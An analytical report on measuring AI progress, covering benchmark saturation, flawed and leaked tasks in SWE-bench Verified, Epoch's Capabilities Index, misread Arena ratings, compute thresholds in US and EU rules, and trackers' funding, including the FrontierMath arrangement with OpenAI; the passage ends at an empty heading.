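A benchmark is *saturated* once scores are too close to its ceiling to tell systems apart. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years.

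Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. For each one, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error, a measure of how much chance typically changes that gap:

saturation index = e^−(gap ÷ standard error)²

The index runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when the gap is small enough to be due to chance. It was at least 0.7, which they count as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

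That number depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. Suppose the best model scores 95 per cent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 92 per cent. Using all 400 questions gives a standard error of 1.7 points and an index of 0.05, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues instead used the square root of the number of questions, here 20, to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results. That gives a standard error of 7.8 points and an index of 0.86, which counts as high. When they tried the full number of questions, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

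The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum. If the top five models all score about 10 per cent, the index is high even though the scores are far below the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation", and a better generation of models could end it.

They found that keeping test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their questions private. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because having more questions reduces the standard error used in the formula. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

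### Faulty tests and leaked answers: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of AI coding after OpenAI released it in August 2024. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a fault reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to fix the fault. The fix counts only if it passes automatic checks that the model has not seen. OpenAI chose the tasks from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three software engineers.

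The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent of the human baseline. Two months before that edition came out, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty checks and leaked answers.

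OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). Some checks were too narrow. One looked for a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail. Other checks were too wide. One covered three separate bugs, although the model received a description of only one.

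The 82 faulty tasks are 16 per cent of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. If no model could solve the faulty tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be about 84 per cent, and the record was already 80.9 per cent.

Some models seemed to have prior knowledge of the tasks. The original repairs are public, so they can end up in training data. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, produced details of both the fault report and the repair when given only a task's identification number.

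OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, these account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record score's rise over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. Leaked answers may not explain all 31 solutions, but they could also have helped models with easier tasks.

Automatic checks can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI repairs that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of these repairs. Narrow checks understate models' ability and lenient ones overstate it, so nobody can correct the scores by adding or subtracting a few points.

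Many benchmarks besides SWE-bench Verified have faults. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder compared the answers of 12 models with the official answers to 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They found 63 wrong official answers, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Errors in about 1 per cent of questions hardly matter when models score 50 per cent, but they can decide the ranking when all the models score above 90. On another benchmark, correcting the faulty questions moved the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place, according to Stanford University (2025).

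Even when a test is sound, scores depend on how it is run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one model scored from 74 to 80 per cent depending on the settings, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, after Epoch improved the software it uses to run models on the test. Epoch retested the most important models and left the older results off its default chart. This kept the remaining scores comparable but shortened the series.

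### Replacing worn-out benchmarks

A yearly report like the AI Index can replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones in each edition, but every replacement starts a new series of scores. Epoch's data on three mathematics tests show this effect. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME is a practice competition paper, and FrontierMath is much harder than either.

| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
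|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | – | 6% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | January 2025 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

In March 2023, GPT-4 scored close to the ceiling on GSM8K and close to zero on OTIS Mock AIME. A reader might conclude that progress in mathematics was nearly over from a chart of the first test alone, or that it did not begin until late 2024 from a chart of the second. The two charts cannot be combined into a single trend because neither shows how much harder OTIS Mock AIME is than GSM8K.

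New benchmarks can also be as faulty as the old ones. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro because it had found less leakage in Pro. It later audited Pro's 731 public tasks and found that about 30 per cent were broken, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

Better tests cost more. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI had experts write the tasks privately and had trained reviewers mark the answers. The company calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". A small tracking project could hardly afford to do this every year.

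### Measuring everything against people

Another way to put different tests on one chart is to express each score as a percentage of the human baseline, as the AI Index does. Readers can then compare speech recognition with coding without knowing anything about either test. However, the chart is reliable only if its human scores are, and Akhtar and colleagues note that these are often missing or inconsistently measured.

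Microsoft's disputed claims about speech recognition are an early example. The company first claimed that its software had matched people in 2016, and repeated the claim in 2017. Based on the figures in WIRED's 2017 article, the software's error rate must have been just under 6 per cent at the first claim and 5 per cent at the second. Between the two claims, IBM and Appen got better results from human transcribers, which put Microsoft's software behind people even though it had not changed. A tracker that had marked 2016 as the year of human parity would have had to move the date to 2017.

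Transcribers differ in skill, and the same person will make fewer mistakes with more time or a colleague to check the work, so neither baseline was a definitive measure of human performance. "Matched humans" means matching particular people under particular conditions. This also applies to the EFF's "solved" labels that depended on a human baseline.

The choice of metric also affects how close software appears to be to human performance. Suppose software misses 6 per cent of words and people miss 5 per cent. The software makes 20 per cent more mistakes than people do, but its accuracy is 99 per cent of the human baseline (94 ÷ 95), which looks like a tie.

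For SWE-bench Verified, the AI Index's figure of nearly 100 per cent is relative to a human baseline and is not the share of tasks solved. The record in February 2026 was 80.9 per cent of tasks, so the figure implies a baseline not much above 81 per cent. The programmers who made the original repairs would presumably score 100 per cent, because the benchmark treats their work as the correct solution, and the best model had reached only 81 per cent of that level.

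Using several human baselines can reduce this problem. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) compares models with groups ranging from average people to experts. On "fluid intelligence", one of its four abilities, models have probably passed average people but not experts. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, they have passed every group, though according to the paper this may reflect recall more than an ability to do science. A tracker would have to recruit and test all these groups for each new benchmark.

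### Joining many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, and puts both on the same scale. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who have taken different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

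A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 per cent. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve, climbing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100 per cent. Each benchmark also has a slope, which sets how steep the middle of the curve is. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Raising a model's expected score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

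The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at the start. A computer finds them by *fitting*, which means adjusting all the values together until the formula's predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no release dates or training compute, so any upward trend comes from the scores alone.

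### An example with one shared test

Suppose that two models have each taken two tests but have only one test in common:

| | Easy test | Shared test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 27% | – |
| Model B | – | 73% | 27% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every test has a slope of 0.1. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a test:

capability − difficulty = ln(score ÷ (100% − score)) ÷ 0.1

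1. Set Model A's capability at 130. Any other number would do equally well.
2. Model A scored 27 per cent on the shared test, which puts it 10 points below the test's difficulty. The difficulty is therefore 140.
3. Model B scored 73 per cent on the same test, which puts it 10 points above the difficulty. Its capability is therefore 150.
4. The same calculation puts the easy test at 110 and the hard test at 160.

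Model B is 20 points ahead. The formula also predicts each model's score on the test it has not taken: about 5 per cent for Model A on the hard test and 98 per cent for Model B on the easy one.

The comparison between the models depends entirely on the shared test. Suppose that Model B had seen some of that test's questions during training and would otherwise have scored 50 per cent. Its capability would then be 140, so the leak would have doubled its lead from 10 points to 20 and made the hard test look 10 points harder than it is. The lead depends just as much on the assumed slope. If the shared test had a slope of 0.2, the lead would be 10 points rather than 20.

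With more models and more shared tests, the computer can estimate the slopes, and one bad score affects the results less. Epoch therefore publishes a general ECI score only for models with at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent. Scores near the ends of the scale are less useful because a single marking mistake there could change the result a great deal. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50 to 51 per cent represents 0.4 points of capability, while a rise from 98 to 99 per cent represents 7 points.

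### Reading an ECI score

ECI units are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling every distance and halving every slope. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Zero has no special meaning, so a model with 150 points is not 15 per cent more capable than one with 130. Only the distances between scores are meaningful, and a gap of 10 points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. The scale has no maximum.

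In November 2026 Epoch switched to Bayesian fitting, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A ranking alone would not show how uncertain the first comparison is. The highest score so far is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2.

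Because Epoch fits all the data together, new results can change the scores of old models. OpenAI's o3 scores about 144 in one of Epoch's tables and 147 in another. A trend should therefore use scores from a single release, as with the AI Index.

There is some evidence that the scale measures something real. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks with enough data.

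The index is less reliable at detecting sudden changes. When Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress did not speed up, their method still detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time. In the real data, they found that progress almost doubled in speed from around April 2024. The timing is plausible, as METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year, but the false-positive rate is too high for the index alone to establish it.

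### What a single number hides

A general score can hide large differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. For someone choosing a model to write software, the coding score may be more useful than the ECI.

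Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show some of what the general index leaves out. None of these scores include speed or price.

The result also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If a test's owner split it into two similar halves and published them separately, the fit would give those questions roughly twice as much weight, even though the models had not changed.

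Faults in the benchmarks also affect Epoch's scores. Developers can train their models to do well on well-known tests, and may publish only their best results. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which reduces selective reporting. Leaked answers can still inflate scores, because a model that has memorised a solution can reproduce it whoever runs the test.

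### Benchmark Reviews

In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a programme that audits benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says it aims to provide "a consistent source of information on benchmark quality". Readers can search for benchmarks that Epoch has marked as verified or flawed, or that it has too little information to judge.

Epoch has marked SWE-bench Verified as flawed. It had previously called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low" and estimated it at 5 to 10 per cent, below the 16 per cent that OpenAI found by auditing only the hardest tasks. A single review can therefore go out of date, especially as models improve and faulty tasks make up more of those still unsolved. Reviews also take time and expertise. At least six engineers checked each of the 138 tasks in OpenAI's audit, and every other benchmark would need the same care.

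## Getting findings to policymakers and checking whether they were used

The trackers have used at least four forms to present their findings to readers who will not work through the data themselves.

| Form | Example | What the reader gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open notebook | EFF, 2017 | All the data, code and charts on one page | Readers have to work out the overall picture themselves |
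| Long report with takeaways | AI Index, 2026 | About 400 pages, with 15 takeaways at the front | Explanations drop out of the short version |
| One-chart note | Epoch AI's Data Insights | One graph and one conclusion | Little context |
| Briefing | Epoch AI's talks to members of Congress | Answers to the official's own questions | No public record |

The 2026 edition of the AI Index condenses its findings into 15 takeaways over three pages, and Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, cut these to 12 short sections for Stanford HAI's website. Each round of shortening can introduce mistakes. The report's takeaways put the use of generative AI in the United Arab Emirates at 64 per cent of the population, but Lynch gives 54 per cent in an almost identical sentence, so at least one figure is wrong.

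Epoch AI has moved towards short pieces. It published 38 Data Insights in 2025, 2.7 times as many as the year before, while its output of longer reports and papers fell by 30 per cent to 14, according to its *2025 impact report* (2026). A journalist can cite a one-chart note on a topic such as the falling price of running AI models without reading anything else. Epoch keeps most of its speculation in a separate newsletter, Gradient Updates, where individual authors sign their own commentary.

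In 2025 its staff also briefed congressional staff, the British government's AI directorate and, at a conference, members of Congress. Officials at a briefing can ask about a particular problem, and the speaker can correct a misunderstanding on the spot, but people outside the room cannot check what the officials heard.

All these forms start from data the tracker already has. The AI Index once tried starting from policymakers' questions instead. *Measurement in AI Policy* describes a forecasting tournament the Index ran with the prediction website Metaculus from December 2018 to December 2019. The organisers used interviews to draw up 100 questions they expected policymakers to find valuable, and forecasters made 2,700 predictions. Their average Brier score was 0.146. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so a perfect forecaster would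 score 0 and someone who answered "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. The result was provisional because many questions were still open.

### A lead of 2.7 per cent

In the takeaways, the AI Index team reports that the gap between American and Chinese models has almost closed. Part of its evidence is that Anthropic's top model led by "just 2.7%" as of March 2026. Lynch repeats the figure under the heading "The Lead Evaporates". Neither version explains what the percentage measures.

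The figure comes from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess organisations rate players. In the technical chapter, Stanford HAI gives the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a rating of 1,464. The lead is therefore:

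(1,503 − 1,464) ÷ 1,464 = 39 ÷ 1,464 ≈ 2.7 per cent

Dividing one Arena rating by the other is a mistake because the ratings, like scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, have no true zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the two ratings would be 503 and 464 and would predict the same votes, but the lead would be 8.4 per cent. If it added 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 1.6 per cent.

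The 39-point difference does have a meaning. On a standard chess-style scale, the higher-rated model's expected share of the votes is:

share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

For a difference of 39 points, this gives about 0.56. If 100 people compared the two models directly, about 56 would prefer the American one and 44 the Chinese one. The same formula can translate other gaps in the chapter:

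| Comparison | Difference in points | Percentage in the AI Index | Expected share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese models, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Closed and open models, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Closed and open models, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |

(Developers publish the parameters of open models for anyone to download, and keep those of closed models private.)

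The percentages make large gaps look small. Few readers would guess from "15.2%" that in May 2023 the best closed model would have won almost three in four votes against the best open one. A lead of 56 votes to 44 is modest, so the AI Index was right that the two countries' models were close on this test.

Even the share of votes does not measure capability directly. Stanford HAI notes that voters may prefer longer or better-styled answers to more accurate ones. It also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that developers could improve their rankings by privately testing several versions of a model. An official who wants to know whether Chinese models are as good as American ones at finding security flaws needs a different test.

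The AI Index is also inconsistent about whether a Chinese model has ever led. One passage in the technical chapter says DeepSeek-R1 trailed by 5 points in February 2025, while another says DeepSeek briefly surpassed the top American systems. The takeaways say it "briefly matched" them and that the two countries have traded the lead several times. The chart description on the web page for Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says American models led throughout.

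A better headline, only slightly longer, would have been "In blind comparisons, users prefer the top American model to the top Chinese one about 56 per cent of the time."

### Do officials need detailed figures?

Even an accurate headline is useful only if it bears on a decision. Discussing AI's effects in areas such as privacy, Ryan Calo told WIRED in 2017 that officials needed strong values and a general grasp of AI more than detailed figures.

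Officials considering whether the police should scan the faces of people in a crowd, for example, need to know that the software often works and sometimes picks out the wrong person. They then have to decide how much surveillance is acceptable. A fall in the best error rate from 3 to 2 per cent would probably not change many minds.

Peter Eckersley's example, the debate about job losses, is different because the speed of progress matters. A government deciding whether to retrain translators would act differently if it expected software to match them in two years rather than 20. Calo and Eckersley could therefore each be right about different decisions.

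*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) was closer to Eckersley's view. It was written by Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a member of the AI Index's steering committee who had moved to Anthropic. They pointed out that governments already use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. The comparison is only partly convincing, because central banks have inflation targets and know roughly what to do when they miss them, whereas most AI benchmarks aren't tied to a decision in this way.

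Their example of facial recognition is stronger. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from companies including IBM and Microsoft, and found that the systems' performance varied with people's gender and skin type. IBM responded by updating its system to reduce the bias. A general understanding of the technology might not have revealed this problem, so detailed measurement can matter even where values are at stake. But Gender Shades was a one-off audit of named products, and IBM could act on its results directly. A tracker that reports the best score in the field gives no company a similar reason to act.

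### From page views to decisions

Epoch AI has published unusually detailed evidence of who uses its work. The weakest evidence concerns its reach. Epoch AI counted 987,000 active website users in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024, but the figure does not show how many were policymakers or what they did with the data. Its newsletter had 10,300 subscribers, about one for every 96 website users.

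Citations in official documents are better evidence that findings were used. In 2025, a Federal Reserve note on AI competition between advanced economies and the International Energy Agency's report on energy and AI both cited Epoch's work. Specialists at both institutions evidently trusted the data enough to use them. But a document can cite a figure as background even if its conclusion would have been the same without it.

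Epoch's paid engagements in 2025 included consultations for the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, two public bodies that deal directly with advanced AI. Commissioned work is stronger evidence of demand than a citation or an invitation to speak, because it shows that an institution had a question and thought the tracker could help answer it. Epoch does not report what either body did differently afterwards.

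It also printed ten testimonials from a survey of its audience. These are weak evidence because Epoch chose which replies to publish in its annual report and was unlikely to include unfavourable ones. None came from a serving official or legislator. Most came from staff at research groups and think tanks. Some respondents only praised Epoch or mentioned how often they cited it.

A few described a particular use. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, for example, wrote that a report on Germany's computing strategy had "relied heavily" on Epoch's database of computing clusters and had informed conversations with senior German policymakers. He did not name a decision that resulted. Trackers' data may often reach governments through researchers who combine it with advice.

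In the introduction to the 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI writes that governments around the world rely on the report, but gives no example.

The best evidence that officials used a tracker's data would be a decision they would have made differently without it. An official's account of changing a draft after seeing the tracker's figures would count. Two versions of a rule would also count if a record showed that the figures prompted the change.

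### Did trackers shape the compute thresholds?

The most promising candidates are compute thresholds, rules that give developers extra duties once a model's training compute passes a set amount. Lawmakers wrote these rules using the same unit as Epoch AI's data on training compute.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required developers to report the results of safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of models in this category must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

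The drafters seem to have had the largest existing models in mind. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the European threshold covers GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The American threshold was about five times GPT-4's training compute, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) confirms that no known model had crossed it by early 2025.

To set the thresholds there, the drafters needed some idea of how much compute GPT-4 had used, which OpenAI had not published. They could have got it from Epoch, the companies, press reports or other researchers, but it is still unclear which they relied on.

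Much of the visible use of tracker-style data came after the decisions had been made. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes a chart of notable models' training compute against the American thresholds. The chart would have been useful to the order's drafters, but the paper appeared more than three months after the order. Epoch consulted for the EU AI Office in 2025, the year after the EU adopted its Act.

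The American figure may also have come from policy researchers. Some had proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, above the compute of any existing system, and the order's figure fits that proposal. In July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out how governments might manage risks from the most advanced models. Its co-authors included staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Markus Anderljung later wrote in a testimonial for Epoch that it was among the organisations he cited most often. Tracker data could have reached the order's drafters through researchers like him, but this is a guess.

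Even if the drafters did use Epoch's data, they may not have needed such detail. Both thresholds are round powers of ten. Epoch's Speculative estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could be wrong by a factor of about 31 in either direction:

- Low end: 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 31 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP
- High end: 2 × 10²⁵ × 31 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The low end is below the European threshold and the high end is above the American one. The estimate was good enough to suggest a suitable power of ten, but a well-informed guess would have been too. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American figure "arbitrary". The thresholds support Calo on this point, since a rough sense of scale would have been enough to set them.

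Trackers may have had more influence on the choice to regulate compute. Officials may have chosen it partly because trackers were already measuring it. By 2023, OpenAI's 2018 analysis and Epoch's database had shown that outsiders could estimate compute for many models and compare the results across decades. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that policymakers have seriously considered few other measures, although researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some support well-designed ones, some would combine them with more direct measures of risk, and others would avoid them.

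### Keeping the thresholds up to date

Tracker data are more clearly useful for judging how a threshold works once it exists. In March 2024, Clark predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected. He argued that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a training run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) later forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶.

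The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new Act. If it raised the threshold because too many ordinary models had crossed it, and published the counts it had used, that would be much better evidence of influence than anything known about the original choice.

A regulator could not simply copy a tracker's figures, however. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final training run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Suppose that a developer used:

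- 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final training run
- 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate training data
- 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for fine-tuning.

The model's total under the Act is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, but a tracker that counted only the final run would put it 20 per cent below.

Putting a measure into law can also make it less informative. At the 2019 Stanford workshop, Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco warned that people try to manipulate a metric once it becomes important. A developer could keep its training compute just under a legal threshold and improve the model in other ways. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many techniques applied after the main training run improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, while using far less compute. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 4.5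 × 10²⁵ and still fall below the European threshold.

### Should governments do the measuring?

*Measurement in AI Policy*, a 2020 paper by Saurabh Mishra, Jack Clark and Ray Perrault, mostly gave advice to researchers. It mentioned that national statistics agencies could update their methods to record public investment in AI research, but did not propose that governments build their own trackers. Its summaries of the talks suggest why governments might struggle to build them. Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania explained that statistics agencies did not regularly collect data on the skills, software and other inputs that companies need to use AI. Michael Page of Georgetown University found that American government spending records were often incomplete or mislabelled, which made it hard to total even the government's own AI spending.

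A year later Whittlestone and Clark did propose that governments measure AI themselves, and repeat the measurements regularly to notice changes. They wanted governments to test products already on the market for harms such as bias, follow research progress, and assess how mature the technology was in areas important to government, such as medical diagnosis or defence. Outside researchers could do some of the work, but governments would set the questions and keep the core data.

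Whittlestone and Clark gave several reasons for not leaving the job to existing trackers. Projects at think tanks and companies might not last. Meta, for example, closed Papers with Code in 2025. Such projects also lacked a government's access to national data. When the AI Index asked national statistics offices for graduate numbers, some did not reply. Whittlestone and Clark also expected a government team to build up expertise that other departments could use.

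Government programmes can be short-lived too, though. Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it.

Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government might set up a measurement body that had little contact with decision-makers. They recommended starting with small pilot projects, each answering a question that a department had asked. One pilot would track the use of AI for particular kinds of work, to help officials prepare for changes in employment. Eckersley had suggested something similar in 2017. The cheapest version of their plan would give more money to agency teams that already did similar work.

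Whittlestone and Clark expected a mixture of public and private work to succeed, and Epoch AI's consultations for the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office fit that description. In 2021, they thought officials could learn a great deal from published papers, public benchmarks and products on sale, and they rejected giving governments privileged access to companies' internal information. Developers now publish less about their most capable models, so what governments would need to collect has changed.

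*The Closing Window* (2026) argues for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware, with legal protection for employees who report problems. Without mandatory reporting, a company could train a dangerous model before any official knew the model existed. Reporting would give governments information that no outside tracker can collect, but they would still have to decide what to measure. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

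## Funding, independence and upkeep: why some projects lasted

Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave the EFF $199,000 in 2016 for work on AI progress. By October 2026 it had given Epoch AI about $47.8 million, roughly 240 times as much. A university backed the AI Index, and Facebook, later Meta, backed Papers with Code.

### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy described the EFF's grant as support for "preliminary work" on policy questions about AI progress. It named Peter Eckersley as the leader and cited his background as a reason for the grant. It did not mention a notebook, so the EFF may have spent part of the money on something else.

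In any case, at Epoch AI's 2025 spending per employee, the EFF's grant would have paid for only one person for ten months. Epoch reports that it spent $5 million that year and had 21 full-time staff, or about $240,000 per person.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Research on "worldview investigations" |
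| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* files Epoch's first grant under potential risks from advanced AI. For its first few years Epoch was not a separate legal body. The charity Rethink Priorities acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving money on its behalf and helping with administration. In early 2023 Epoch was trying to raise $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023, and that April Open Philanthropy gave it more than that amount. Epoch became an independent non-profit in early 2025.

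Epoch's other listed donors have given about $2.2 million, including $600,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96 per cent of the donations with a published amount. This figure excludes gifts under $70,000 and paid work. Epoch would have some time to adjust if Coefficient Giving withdrew. It raised $10.3 million in 2025 and left $5.3 million unspent, enough for another year at the same rate of spending.

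Coefficient Giving also has a practical reason to keep funding Epoch AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its AI governance grants, told Epoch that his team often uses figures from Epoch's reports when estimating how soon advanced AI will arrive. Those estimates affect which grants the team makes.

The AI Index has had a wider range of supporters, but the lists of them don't include amounts. AI100 provided the first money, and Stanford HAI named Google, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as sponsors of the 2017 report. For the 2024 edition, the AI Index listed Google, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the data company Quid and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. The 2026 edition shows its supporters only as logos, which an online wiki entry, *AI Index*, identifies as the same five plus the Indian technology company Infosys. Stanford HAI depends on philanthropic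 gifts, according to its *AI Index*.

Meta was the sole owner of Papers with Code from December 2019. The team therefore did not have to raise money, but nobody else was obliged to fund the project when Meta lost interest.

### What OpenAI bought with FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch said that models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored less than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, with a score of just over 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

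OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath and owned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not share the problems with another company without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

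Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know any of this. Epoch had told them to keep their work secret and to avoid discussing the problems by email. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, complaining that contributors had been unable to make an informed choice. Some might have refused to help an AI company improve its models.

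Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and it had told only some of them.

The amount OpenAI paid is not public. One commenter on the post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate the cost of the benchmark at $400,000 to $2 million. The estimate is probably too high, because the commenter assumed about 1,000 problems and OpenAI had commissioned 300.

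### Could anyone trust the o3 score?

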